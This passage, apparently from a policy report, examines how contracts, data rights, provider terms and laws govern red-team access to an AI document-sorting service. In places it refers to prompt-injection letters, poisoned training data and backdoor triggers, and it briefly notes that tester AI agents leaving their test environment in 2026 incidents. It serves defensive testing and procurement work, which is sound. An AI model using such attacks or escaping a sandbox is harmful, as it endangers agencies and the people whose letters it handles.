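Testers could need permission from the contractor, the licensor and a data supplier to search for poisoned examples and backdoors. If each takes ten working days to answer and the contractor asks the other two one after the other, approval takes six weeks, and the service has three new releases in that time. Asking all three at once would take two weeks, but any of them could still stop the test.

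The Department of War's manual on cyber testing treats the permissions as separate items. The working group has to negotiate physical access to the contractor's premises, the suppliers' development environments and the cloud infrastructure. Separate provisions cover use of the contractor's test laboratories and the right to reverse-engineer software (work out from the finished program how it was built) or receive its source code, so a programme that obtains physical access may still lack the others. The testers also have to confirm before each test that they may operate on any outside networks it will touch. Standard's sample list of test assets describes source code access only as something that may be available, depending on the contract.

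### How US defence data rights work

Data rights are a buyer's legal rights to use, copy and share the data and software that a contractor delivers. For US defence contracts, the main rules are in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). For products that are not commercial, the rights depend largely on who paid for the development:

- **Unlimited rights** apply when the government paid for all of it. The government may use the material for any purpose and share it with anyone.
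- **Government purpose rights** apply when both sides paid. The government may share the material with outsiders who are doing government work, but not for commercial use. After five years, unless the parties agree on another period, these become unlimited rights.
- **Limited rights** apply to technical data about something the contractor developed entirely at its own expense. The government may use the data internally but can rarely show it to outsiders.
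- **Restricted rights** are the equivalent for software that the contractor paid for. Each copy may run on only one computer at a time, and the government can again rarely share it.

There are exceptions. For example, the government normally gets unlimited rights in the information it needs to install, operate and maintain a product, whoever paid for the development, but not in detailed manufacturing data. The parties can also negotiate a special licence.

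For commercial software, the government generally accepts the licence that the seller offers the public, unless the licence conflicts with federal procurement law or does not meet the users' needs. The rules also do not require sellers to hand over technical information that they do not normally give customers. A model licensor that has never shown its training data to any customer can therefore refuse to show it to the Pentagon.

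The rights apply separately to each part of a product, down to the smallest part whose costs the parties can practicably separate. If the Pentagon bought the document-sorting service and had its parts delivered, the rights might divide as follows.

| Part | Who paid for its development | Rights in a delivered copy | May an outside red team examine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that files the letters | Government | Unlimited | Yes |
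| Tool that prepares letters for training | Government and contractor | Government purpose | Yes, for government work |
| Filter that detects hostile letters | Contractor | Restricted | Only under an exception |
| Design drawings for the contractor's letter scanner | Contractor | Limited | Only under an exception |
| Base model | Licensor, as a commercial product | Whatever the licence grants | Only if the licence allows it |

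The most useful exception is for firms that give the government independent advice or technical help on a programme. They may see limited and restricted material if they are neither affiliated with the contractor nor in direct competition with it. The material's owner can require them to sign a confidentiality agreement. An outside red team could qualify, but a company that sells a competing letter-sorting product could not.

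Contractors must list the material they intend to restrict in their bids and mark it when they deliver it. Testers should read that list before the government awards the contract, while it can still negotiate.

A tester should identify a clause by its title, date and full text in the contract itself, rather than by its number alone, because the procurement rules are being rewritten. Before the rewrite, DFARS 252.227-7013 covered technical data about non-commercial products, 252.227-7014 covered non-commercial software, and 252.227-7015 covered technical data about commercial products. Commercial software had no equivalent standard clause, only a policy in DFARS 227.7202 and the seller's licence. Most civilian agencies used Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) clause 52.227-14. An executive order of April 2025 started the rewrite, and agencies began to apply new text through temporary deviations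 before the formal regulations changed. Two contracts signed a few months apart may therefore use different wording.

### A right to use something does not deliver it

Data rights govern what the government may do with material but don't require the contractor to deliver it, so the agency could have unlimited rights in the filing program and still have nothing to test. Defence contracts specify deliveries in a contract data requirements list, which names each item and its due date. The Department of War's manual tells working groups to use these lists to obtain the contractor's security test results, design information and data on the protection of its software pipelines, among other things. An item missing from the list may stay with the contractor even if the government paid for it.

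A delivered copy also goes out of date. Suppose the contractor has to deliver the current model every 13 weeks but replaces it in the live service two weeks after each delivery. For the other 11 weeks, about 85% of the time, the testers have a model that the clerks no longer use. Delivering a copy every two weeks would solve that problem, but the contract would still have to grant separate access to the pipeline for the tests that need it.

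The problem is more basic if the agency buys document sorting only as a service, because the contractor then delivers rankings and keeps all the software on its own cloud account. Since no software changes hands, the funding categories matter little, and the testers' access depends almost entirely on the terms of the service.

Testers may lack even data that a system could easily produce. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that programmes have to contract for expanded diagnostic instruments, including those that record how an algorithm reaches its decisions. If the contract for the document-sorting service does not require the model's probabilities, the contractor may never store them. Testers in June would then have no record of how close a failed attack in March came to succeeding, even if the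 contractor cooperated.

### Where weights, training data and logs fit

The DFARS definitions were written for conventional software and do not mention model weights, which could plausibly count as either a computer program or a computer database. They define a program as a set of instructions, rules or routines that can make a computer perform an operation, and a database as a collection of data in a form that a computer can process. The definition of software excludes databases.

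The model's weights could count as software because they determine what the service does, much as code does in an ordinary program. The definition of software also includes formulae and related material that would allow someone to reproduce the software, and nobody could reproduce the document-sorting service without its weights. The weights could also count as data because a weights file, at least in the safetensors format, holds numbers and no instructions.

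Whether model weights count as software or technical data hardly matters if the government paid for the whole model, because it gets unlimited rights either way. If the contractor paid, the government gets restricted rights in software or limited rights in technical data. Restricted rights would allow each copy to run on only one computer at a time, which would slow down an attack suite that normally runs on many. The classification matters most for a commercial base model. If its weights are software, the licensor's own licence applies, but if they are technical data, the government gets some standard rights to use them internally.

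Fine-tuning makes the question harder. Suppose the licensor paid for the base model and the government paid to fine-tune it. If the contractor adjusted every weight, nobody can separate the two contributions. The government might claim at least government purpose rights, while the contractor might reply that a commercial product with minor modifications is still commercial. The licensor could object that the contractor had no power to grant rights in the base model. If the contractor instead trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights stored in its own file, the government has a much clearer claim to it, but the adapter is of little use to testers without the base model.

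It is unclear whether US copyright law protects model weights, because the law requires a human author and an automated process produces the weights. A licensor can still control access through its contracts and by keeping the weights secret.

Training data may fall outside these categories. Technical data has to be scientific or technical, and a letter about a late benefit payment is neither. The agency supplied the real letters and can keep its rights in them by contract. Synthetic letters, which the contractor generates by computer to add to the real ones, are more likely to cause a dispute. If the contractor used its own money to make them before the contract, it will probably regard both the letters and the method of making them as its property. If it used the agency's money and the agency's letters to make them, the agency has a good argument for seeing them, but only a clear contract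 clause would prevent a dispute.

For logs, the most relevant defence rule is the cloud-computing clause, DFARS 252.239-7010. It covers the government's data and also "government-related data", which the contractor creates or obtains by storing, processing or communicating the government's data. A record of how the service ranked each letter fits this definition well. The contractor must give the government access to such data for audits, inspections and similar purposes, but the clause does not mention red-team attacks. The definition excludes the contractor's business records and any software code or algorithms that are not uniquely applied to the government's data. The agency could therefore argue that weights fine-tuned only on its own letters are government-related data, but the contractor and the licensor would probably dispute this. Naming weights, training data and logs separately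 in the contract avoids most of these arguments.

### What the cloud company may forbid

The cloud company shares its machines among many customers, so it has good reason to restrict attacks on them. Large providers usually let customers attack their own virtual machines and programs, but ban attacks on the shared infrastructure or other customers, and tests that flood the network. Someone testing the document-sorting service could normally read the permissions on the contractor's own storage without breaking these rules. Sending thousands of huge PDFs to see whether the service slows down might break the rule against flooding.

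The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook Addendum* (2019) explains how the type of cloud service affects the scope of a test. The more of the system the provider runs, the less the customer's testers can normally examine.

| What the customer rents | What the provider runs | What the customer's testers should plan to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as virtual machines | The hardware and the software that divides it among customers | The operating system, supporting software, application and development process |
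| A platform for building and running applications | The operating system and supporting software as well | The application, development environment, data security and recovery |
| Finished software | Nearly everything | Access controls, encryption, recovery, availability and connections to other systems |

The addendum warns that the contract may restrict or prohibit tests of the layers the provider runs. In that case, it falls back on the provider's existing security assessments. Under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, accredited outside assessors examine a provider and reassess it periodically. Testers can read the assessors' reports and look for gaps.

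The Department of Defense considers such approval necessary but not sufficient. The assessors examine the security of the cloud, while the customer is responsible for how it sets up its own system there. For example, a contractor might use the provider's sound login service to give every clerk permission to change the training data. The assessment of the provider would not reveal that mistake.

The addendum reports that most breaches come from customers misconfiguring their cloud services, though it does not name the research behind this. A ban on testing the provider's layers may therefore matter less than it seems. The forgotten folder in the red team's attack on the document-sorting service was one such mistake, and testers could find it without attacking anything the cloud company owns. They would still miss a flaw in the provider's login service, which could affect every customer at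 once.

Some tests also need the provider's help. The Department of Defense wanted contracts to require providers to supply system logs, recordings of network traffic, technical staff and a realistic test environment. It advised testers to review these contracts before approval, when gaps are easiest to fix. If the test environment fully matches the real one, testers can run disruptive attacks there without harming the live system. The provider's published rules still apply to the test environment if it runs on the same shared machines.

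The 2019 addendum is now in DOT&E's *Guidance Archive*, and version 3 of the cyber testing guidebook covers commercial clouds in its Appendix H. Acting director Raymond O'Toole still described testing in commercial clouds as a "challenge" in the *Director's Introduction* to DOT&E's fiscal 2024 annual report, and he urged the Pentagon to contract for the best security features available there. He did not say how much of the difficulty came from contracts rather than cost or technology, so his remarks are not evidence that cloud companies are turning military testers away.

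### Model providers' terms and safe harbours

A model provider's terms can forbid the actions that make up a security test. Providers commonly ban attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, reverse-engineer the model or extract data from it. An attacker who mails the agency a letter containing a prompt injection has no contract with the provider, but the agency's red team may need the provider's permission to test with the same letter.

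The provider can also enforce its terms automatically. If the contractor reaches the model through the provider's online interface, an attack suite looks like a long series of abusive requests, and the provider may suspend the account. If the live service uses the same account, a suspension would also stop it from ranking the agency's letters. The contractor should get written permission and run the tests from a separate account. Even then, the provider's filters may block some attacks before they reach the model.

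A contractor that holds a model's weights doesn't need the provider's interface to test it, but is still bound by the licence. The licence might allow the contractor to run and fine-tune the model but not to give a copy to anyone else, which would rule out testing on an offline computer controlled by the testers. A broad ban on reverse engineering might also cover a backdoor scan, since the scan works by studying the weights. The contractor could then offer an observed test on its own computers, if the licensor agrees that the test isn't reverse engineering.

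Some software licences restrict what customers may publish about a product's performance. Database companies have used such terms since the 1980s, after a professor published unflattering comparisons of their products' speed. A publication ban would still let the agency test the document-sorting service and demand a repair, but it might stop the agency from warning another agency that uses the same base model. The other agency would then have to find the weakness itself.

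A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. It needs a legal part, a promise not to sue, and a technical part, a promise not to close the researchers' accounts. A company that offers only the legal part can still end a study by blocking access. Safe harbours are most useful to independent researchers, who have no contract with anyone in the chain. The agency's testers are better off with specific permission, because a general promise to researchers may not cover the contractor's pipeline or the letters in it.

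Government policy gives researchers limited protection. In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and states can still prosecute under their own laws. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on bias and similar problems in generative AI from the federal ban on breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office had concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

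### Secrets, bought data, privacy and classification

Some limits would remain even if every company wanted to help. Information counts as a trade secret in US law only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A contractor that showed testers its training method without a confidentiality agreement could lose both the secret and its legal protection. Companies may also fear that documents they give to a public agency will be released in response to a public-records request. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but the company may have to explain why a document qualifies.

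The terms on purchased data can prevent outside testers from reading it. If the contractor buys 50,000 business letters to improve the model, the seller may allow training on them but forbid showing them to third parties, including outside testers. The contractor might let a tester run a program that searches the letters and reports only totals. The search could reveal 300 copies of the same odd sentence, but the tester could not read the letters containing them to judge whether the copies were part of an attack.

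In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies disclose records about individuals, so the agency itself needs a lawful basis for letting outsiders read its letters. It could remove names and addresses first, but that might destroy the evidence. If an attacker used an invented surname as a backdoor's trigger, removing all the surnames would also remove the trigger. It would be better for a small team to search for triggers in the original letters, in the secure room, and use altered copies for everything else.

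Classification can stop engineers from fixing a weakness as well as from finding it. The Department of War's manual requires test plans and reports to follow the programme's classification rules. If those rules classify the details of a successful attack, only engineers with the right clearance and a need to know may read the report. The contractor's usual engineers may then know that an attack worked but not be allowed to see the letter that caused it, so they cannot add the letter to the regression set. A programme should find out before the test which engineers can receive the results.

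### The dispute over intellectual property

Contractors have reasonable arguments for limiting access. Their training methods may be worth far more than the contract. A contractor that shares computers among several customers has to protect its other customers during a test. Contractors may also have set their prices assuming that no outsider would enter the pipeline, in which case a new demand for access means unpaid work. If buyers insist on too much access, some of the best commercial suppliers may not sell to them.

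The Department of Defense's AI testing guidebook accepts much of this. It recognises that some information is worth far more to a contractor than the cost of handing it over, and that contractors may be reluctant to share synthetic data. But it says that withholding such data makes testing more extensive and slower. Testers who know what the model was trained on and how earlier versions performed can concentrate on the conditions where it is likely to fail. Without that information, they have to test everything more thoroughly.

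Suppose the agency receives 40 kinds of letter and wants to know how accurately the service ranks each kind. Without information about the training data, its testers try 300 letters of each kind, or 12,000 in all. If a clerk needs two minutes to decide each letter's correct rank, the work takes 400 hours. Now suppose the testers learn from the contractor's records that 30 kinds had plenty of real examples and did well in earlier tests, while the other ten relied mostly on synthetic letters. They could then try 50 letters of each of the 30 kinds and 300 of each of the other ten. That is 4,500 letters, which would take 150 hours per test instead of 400.

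The guidebook suggests asking for bids with different levels of sharing, which would let the agency compare the savings with the price. In this example, with four tests a year and clerks' time at $40 an hour, having the records would save $40,000 a year. The agency should pay if the contractor charged an extra $25,000 a year to share them, but at an extra $100,000 it would need a reason beyond saving clerks' time.

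Security may be that better reason, because the synthetic examples might contain a backdoor's trigger, which testers would probably not find with extra test letters. According to the guidebook, developers are also expected to use synthetic data especially where a system must handle rare but important events. In the document-sorting service, those might include threats of violence or reports of a child in danger. So the examples the contractor most wants to keep private may be the ones used to teach the model to recognise the most urgent letters.

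The Department of Defense gives no measurements of how much longer tests take when contractors withhold data, and it notes that the value of information varies too much between systems to generalise. Its guidebook is also written for government testers, who benefit from wider access. Its argument is still convincing for training data and test history, which directly affect what testers need to examine, but it is weaker for secrets that have little to do with the test. For example, testers don't need to know how the contractor generates its synthetic letters to check whether the release gate rejects an unsigned model. A contractor can reasonably ask which test needs each item, and an agency that cannot answer should probably drop the request.

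### Procurement guidance since 2023

In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found that the Department of Defense had no AI-specific guidance for buying major systems that contain AI. The department's AI testing guidebook still cited that finding in February 2025, and warned that programmes using the ordinary procurement clauses would need to take special care to get access to training data and models. For experiments and prototypes, it referred programmes to a separate *AI Acquisition Guidebook*, which explains contracting step by step. It left the individual services and agencies to set policy on contracts for checking training data.

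The Pentagon has issued more guidance since GAO's report, much of it for testers. Manual 5000.101 of December 2024 lists the access to AI systems that testers should seek. Appendix I of the June 2025 cyber testing guidebook contains sample contract language that programs can adapt, according to Standard. The sample language covers the contractor's support for government tests, tests of cloud systems, deliveries and incentives. Under the Department of War's 2026 manual, program managers must put cyber testing requirements in their contracts, and the department's acquisition chief is responsible for developing and enforcing policy on the contract language.

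Civilian agencies have had separate guidance since April 2025, when the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. It tells agencies to address ownership of data and intellectual property in their contracts and to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. It does not apply to national security systems.

None of these documents changes a contract already in force. If the agency signed a three-year contract for the document-sorting service without a right to test the live pipeline, the contractor can refuse testing or ask for more money until the agency renegotiates. The contractor will release 78 versions over those three years.

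## Securing access by contract or by law

An agency buying an AI system can negotiate access most easily before it signs a contract, while several suppliers still want the work. It should first decide which tests it needs, then ask bidders what the access would cost, list what the contractor must deliver, and write the clauses last. Some laws also let outsiders examine an AI system without a contract, but those outsiders do not work for the agency.

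### Before the request for proposals

A buyer issues a request for proposals to describe the work and invite bids. The Department of War manual requires a programme to set up its cyber working group before it issues the first request or makes any contractual commitment. If testers joined after the award, everything they needed would require a change to the contract, and no competing bidder would keep the price down.

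For the document-sorting service, the working group can add the access each test needs to the test schedule. Standard does something similar for her invented emergency dispatch system. Her penetration testers need a separate network, tools and permission to use them, and her cloud tests need access to the cloud environment. She also lists what the government should request from bidders, including full working copies of the system, realistic data, system logs and the vulnerability scanners that the developer uses.

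According to Standard, the sample contract language in Appendix I of the cyber testing guidebook covers four sections of a US government request. The last column of the table shows how the agency might use them.

| Section | Purpose | What the agency could put there |
|---|---|---|
| C | Describes the work | The contractor supports the agency's tests, joins the table-top exercise and uses qualified staff for its own security tests |
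| F | Sets deliveries and performance | Test results before each release; other items on fixed dates |
| L | Tells bidders what to submit | A price for each level of access; a list of tests that any supplier's terms forbid |
| M | Explains how the buyer will compare bids | Total cost at the expected number of retests; what testers could find out at each level |

Section M deserves particular care because, if the agency scores bids only on price, a supplier that includes good access will lose to one that leaves it out. None of the headings Standard lists for the appendix mentions model weights or training data, so the agency has to add those itself.

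The Department of Defense's *T&E Companion Guides* include an older guide, *Integrating T&E into DoD Acquisition Contracts*. The department's 2011 contract guidance already covered statistical methods for planning tests. These methods let the buyer specify in the contract how strong the evidence must be and leave the choice of testing method to the contractor. For example, the buyer could require an attack success rate below 1% with 95% confidence, measured on attacks that the engineers have not seen.

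### Pricing several levels of access

Suppose the agency asks for prices at different levels of access, as the Pentagon suggests, and receives two bids for supporting its independent testers. The prices cover the contractor's staff and computers, and the agency pays the testers separately.

Bid A gives query access, and each retest costs $60,000 because engineers have to collect any other records that the testers request. Bid B adds pipeline access for $500,000 a year. Testers can then look up hashes, settings and permissions themselves, so each retest costs only $35,000. The bids cost the same when

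*60,000n = 500,000 + 35,000n, so n = 500,000 / 25,000 = 20 retests a year.*

| Retests a year | Bid A | Bid B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (quarterly) | $240,000 | $640,000 | A is $400,000 cheaper |
| 12 (monthly) | $720,000 | $920,000 | A is $200,000 cheaper |
| 20 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | None |
| 26 (every release) | $1,560,000 | $1,410,000 | B is $150,000 cheaper |
| 32 (every release and six triggers) | $1,920,000 | $1,620,000 | B is $300,000 cheaper |

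The choice depends on how often the contractor will release, which the agency can only estimate. If the agency signs for Bid B and the contractor then slows to monthly releases, the expected saving of $150,000 becomes an extra cost of $200,000. The agency could start with Bid A and negotiate an option to switch to Bid B at the same price each year.

The two bids also provide different evidence. With Bid A, testers cannot confirm for themselves that the deployed model is the one they tested, or find out who can write to the registry. An agency that expects 12 retests a year has to decide whether that information is worth $200,000. If the contractor's own pipeline runs the routine tests and outside testers come only once a quarter, a third bid may be better. The contractor might, for example, open the pipeline for one week at each outside test and charge $100,000 per test, including support.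 Four tests would cost $400,000, and this third bid would be cheaper than Bid B for up to seven tests a year.

A price per retest also gives officials a reason to skip retests, and the contractor may profit from its own mistakes. Under Bid A, an official who is short of money can save $60,000 by skipping one retest. If six of the 32 retests in the last row followed failed repairs, the agency would pay $360,000 for those six. The contract should make the contractor bear the cost of any retest that follows a failed repair.

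### Naming the deliverables

The manual's list of deliverables also includes test plans, due before formal testing begins, and test evidence that each repair works. The standard matches deliverables to individual tests. For example, a network scan produces a report and a repair plan, while a recovery test produces results and documented recovery times. The document-sorting service needs further deliverables because it contains a model.

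| Deliverable | When it is due | What testers do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed list of hashes for the model, prompt, program and settings | Before every release | Confirm that every report concerns the same version |
| Results of every attack, with the template it came from | Before every release | Recalculate the attack success rate and allow for similar attacks |
| Record of new training data, its sources and its hashes | At every retraining | Look for new sources and altered files |
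| Software bill of materials | Before every release | Search for known vulnerabilities |
| Copy of the fine-tuned weights, placed in the secure room | Every quarter | Search for backdoors |
| Results of a rollback, with the time each step took | Every quarter | Check that staff can restore a safe version |
| Results of the old attack and new variations after a repair | By the repair deadline | Repeat a sample of them |

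The contract should specify a file format, a recipient and a date for each item. Otherwise the contractor could meet its obligation with a one-page summary stating that 99.7% of attacks failed, and testers could not tell whether the letters came from 300 templates or 30. Even a complete list of results is hard to use if it arrives as a scanned document that someone has to retype.

### Clauses on access, retests and deadlines

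The access clause should name each environment and artefact that testers may use. If a contractor has promised only "reasonable access", it can meet that promise with a guided tour and slides. For the document-sorting service, the clause could give testers read-only access to the live pipeline, permission to change a complete test copy of it, and use of the fine-tuned weights and training data in the secure room. Under the manual, every test plan defines how freely testers may move through the system and adapt as they learn. The contract should also allow this freedom, or testers will need new permission whenever they find something unexpected.

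A retest clause requires the contractor to tell the agency when any trigger on the agency's list occurs. Without it, the agency might not learn for months that the licensor has supplied a new base model, because it cannot see the change itself. The clause could give the contractor one working day to report a trigger after learning of it. It should also specify what happens until the retest is complete. If the trigger is a new base model, the old version would stay in service until the new one passed. A break-in might require the service to switch to sorting by date.

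Deadlines for access prevent a contractor from agreeing to a test and then delaying it until the contractor has replaced the version the tester wanted to examine. If engineers take three weeks to create the tester's account, that version will already be gone. Two working days is a reasonable limit for read-only access that both sides agreed on in advance. A visit to the secure room may need two weeks' notice.

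Repair deadlines should depend on the harm. If a hostile letter can extract another person's correspondence, the contract could require the contractor to disable the lookup tool within 24 hours and repair it before turning it back on. A misleading error message could wait for two releases. The manual calls for contracts to make the contractor responsible for fixing exploitable weaknesses that lead the government to reject a system. Without such a clause, the contractor could bill the government for the repair as extra work.

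A repair deadline also needs a consequence. Suppose the agency withholds $20,000 for each month that a repair is late, and the repair would cost the contractor $50,000. In the middle of a long contract, the contractor would be better off making the repair, but with two months left, it would lose only $40,000 by doing nothing. The agency could prevent this by holding back a larger final payment until the contractor has repaired every serious weakness. It could also pay a bonus for early repairs. A bonus for having few findings would be a mistake, because it would reward the contractor for making the tests harder to carry out.

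### Clauses on suppliers, secrets and permission to attack

A flow-down clause requires the contractor to put the same duties in its contracts with the licensor, the cloud company and anyone who sells it training data. The suppliers' deadlines have to be shorter than the contractor's. If the contractor must arrange a backdoor scan within ten working days but the licensor may take 15 to answer, the testers will still have to wait. In its cloud addendum, the Department of Defense (2019) wanted testers to make sure every commercial cloud contract contained language on security testing.

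Large licensors and cloud companies may refuse to change their standard terms for one small customer. The agency should find this out before the award by requiring bidders to attach each supplier's written consent. Where a supplier refuses, the bidder should name the tests that the supplier's terms rule out and offer a substitute, such as a scan that the licensor runs while the agency's testers watch. The agency can then weigh each bid's price against the number of tests it rules out.

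Confidentiality terms have to protect both sides. Testers must not reveal the contractor's training methods or use them for another client, and the contractor must not copy the independent test set from its logs or train on it. If the terms are too broad, a contractor could mark every finding as secret and prevent the agency from warning anyone else. The Department of Defense's *Software DT&E in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) treats sharing and reusing test results as necessary for a programme to succeed. The agency could reserve the right to give findings to other public bodies immediately, and to publish a short description after 90 days or once the contractor has repaired the weakness, whichever comes first. The 90-day limit prevents the contractor from keeping a weakness secret by never repairing it.

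Written authorisation protects testers from prosecution and from having their accounts closed. It should name the people, systems, methods and dates, and it has to come from every company whose systems the test will touch. Before government tests, the manual requires a review of the rules of engagement, including lists of approved and forbidden targets. The red team for the document-sorting service should carry a copy of the authorisation with telephone numbers for the people who know about the attack, so that a guard or an engineer who discovers the test can check that it is genuine.

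The liability clause divides the cost when a permitted attack causes damage. The contractor could reasonably pay to restore systems that it should have backed up, the tester for damage outside the permitted scope, and the agency for the remaining losses up to a stated limit. The clause should make the tester responsible for what its AI agents do. After the incidents of 2026, a tester cannot reasonably claim that an agent leaving its test environment was unforeseeable. The tester's insurance also has to cover damage by agents.

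Payment terms elsewhere in the contract can discourage the contractor from cooperating with tests. Suppose the agency deducts $10,000 for each day the service is unavailable, and an authorised attack stops it for two days. The contractor would lose $20,000 and would probably resist the next test. The agency should waive the deduction for outages caused by permitted tests but still record how long the recovery took.

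### Clauses on logs and the end of the contract

Logs are useful only if they are kept for longer than it takes to discover an attack. If the contractor's cloud service deletes logs after 90 days and quarterly tests are 91 days apart, the first records of an intrusion on the day after one test could be gone before the next test begins. The investigation would then need several more weeks. Keeping logs for a year would leave enough time for most investigations, and the contractor should keep the signed release packages for as long. A longer period would help in a few cases, but the logs contain personal details, and a leak would do more harm as they accumulate. The clause should require the contractor to delete the logs after a year unless an investigation is under way.

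The agency may also need access after the contract ends. If the contract ends in June and a former employee of the contractor reveals in July that someone poisoned the corrections in March, the agency has to work out which letters the service buried. To do that, it needs the final model, the training records, the logs and someone who can explain them. The contract could require the contractor to deposit a complete package with an escrow agent (a neutral company that stores material for both sides) and to answer questions at an agreed hourly rate for 12 months.

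At the same time, the contractor should cancel the agency's accounts, delete its copies of the letters and certify that it has done so. The fine-tuned weights are harder to deal with because they may contain details from the letters. The agency could require the contractor to delete its own copy of the weights and leave only the one in escrow. That would also prevent the contractor from reusing the model for another customer, so the contractor will want to know about the condition before it sets a price.

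### Who hires and pays the tester

The contractor could hire the testers itself. It knows the system and can usually arrange access in days. But the contractor also decides which firm to invite back, so a testing firm that earns $300,000 a year from the contractor has a strong reason not to offend it. This conflict of interest would weaken the independence that the manual requires of testers.

If the agency hires the testers, that conflict is removed, but a smaller one may remain. The official in charge of the document-sorting service may have promised it by a certain date, and a failed test would embarrass both the official and the contractor. A different office in the agency should choose the testers and agree on their fee. The testers should send the full report to both offices at the same time, so that nobody can soften it first.

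The agency ultimately pays for most tests, because a contractor that pays the testers will include the cost in its price. Who pays therefore matters less than who selects the testers, who can dismiss them and who receives the report. The form of the fee can also distort the results. Testers paid $2,000 per finding may report 50 trivial faults, while those on a fixed fee may stop early. The agency could pay a fixed fee for an agreed number of days and require a record of what the testers tried, including failed attacks. It should avoid testers who would also sell the repairs.

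Any US government agency can hire testers through a standing agreement that the Pentagon has negotiated. Tradewinds' *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)* lists no ordering fee and covers buying, developing, integrating and operating AI test tools, and using them to test models and software. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) manages the agreement with an Army contracting office. Under CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022), an agency orders services by issuing a "call order", and the companies in the agreement must have a fair opportunity to compete for it.

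This route lets the agency choose its own testers without writing a full contract from scratch. It does not oblige the supplier of the document-sorting service to give them access, so the agency still needs the access clause. The agreement also covers companies that develop AI tools, so the agency should check that a firm would not be testing its own product or a competitor's. The guide dates from July 2022, so a buyer should confirm which companies the agreement now covers and when it closes before relying on it.

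### What US procurement rules require

Congress included two sections on AI security in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 (Public Law 119-60; Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Section 1512 covers the Pentagon's own policy, and section 1513 covers the AI it buys.

GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* reported that section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a policy on AI security. The policy must cover the whole life of a system, industry standards, staff training and threats specific to AI. The act became law on 18 December 2025, so the deadline was 16 June 2026. Section 1512 also required a report to Congress by 31 August. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* listed what the report must cover, including current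 practices, gaps, commercial products that protect running AI systems, and any further powers or money the department needs. Suppliers have no new duties under this section until the department writes them into contracts.

Section 1513 could affect suppliers more directly. It requires a framework for the cyber and physical security of AI that the department acquires. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the department must write the framework into its procurement rules and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The framework would apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. If the Pentagon bought the document-sorting service, the framework could cover the cloud company as well as the contractor. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) notes that the department has to weigh the costs of its requirements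 against the benefits, so the document-sorting service might face lighter rules than a system that selects targets.

CMMC is a scheme for assessing how well contractors protect information. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification* (2025), the part of the procurement rules that puts CMMC into contracts, applies to contractors' unclassified information systems. It took effect before Congress passed section 1513. A CMMC assessment could help show that the contractor controls who can open its files, but it would not show whether a hostile letter can manipulate the model.

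Lawfare identifies AI security as an area where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree, which makes the department more likely to carry out both sections. But a contractor could meet every security standard and still refuse to let the buyer's red team into its pipeline, so defence buyers should keep their own access clauses.

White House memorandum M-25-22, which also covers data and intellectual property, directs civilian agencies to plan for continued testing and monitoring and to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. It leaves the details to each contract, so an agency that copied its general language would still have to specify who may enter the pipeline, how soon, and what they may do there.

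The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, published a draft AI clause in March 2026. The draft mainly covered government data, including how suppliers may use it, and incident reporting. An agency that buys through those contracts should check which version of the clause, if any, its contract includes. A duty to report incidents would help after someone had noticed a break-in, but it would not replace testing to detect break-ins.

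### Inspection powers in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The document-sorting service's base model would probably be one. The Commission can demand documents and information from the model's provider. If those are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk (broadly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

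To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This goes beyond query access, but a provider might dispute how far it extends because the article does not name weights or training data. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

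The Commission does not appear to have published an evaluation under these powers yet. The agency could not order one, and an evaluation of the base model would not cover the contractor's fine-tuning, prompt or database permissions. The act's confidentiality rules might also keep the detailed findings from the agency. A more immediate benefit is the documentation that providers must give to companies that build their models into other systems. The contractor could use it to plan tests but would still need permission to run them.

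The act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include some used in employment, public services and policing. These systems must have an appropriate level of cyber security throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The act does not set a maximum attack success rate or a testing interval, so passing the agency's 1% limit would not by itself prove compliance.

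National authorities will be able to see much more of a high-risk system than a buyer normally can. They can get full access to its documentation and to its training, validation and test data, remotely if necessary. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to judge compliance and if other tests and audits have not settled the question. The system's provider must have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs from them. This requirement would strengthen a contractor's position with a reluctant licensor.

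The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until the duties apply, no authority can penalise a company for breaching the cyber security duty. A system that ranks emergency calls for dispatch would be high-risk under the act, but one that sorts ordinary letters might not be, depending on what the agency does with the rankings. The act does not cover systems used only for military or defence purposes.

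### Audits under Illinois law

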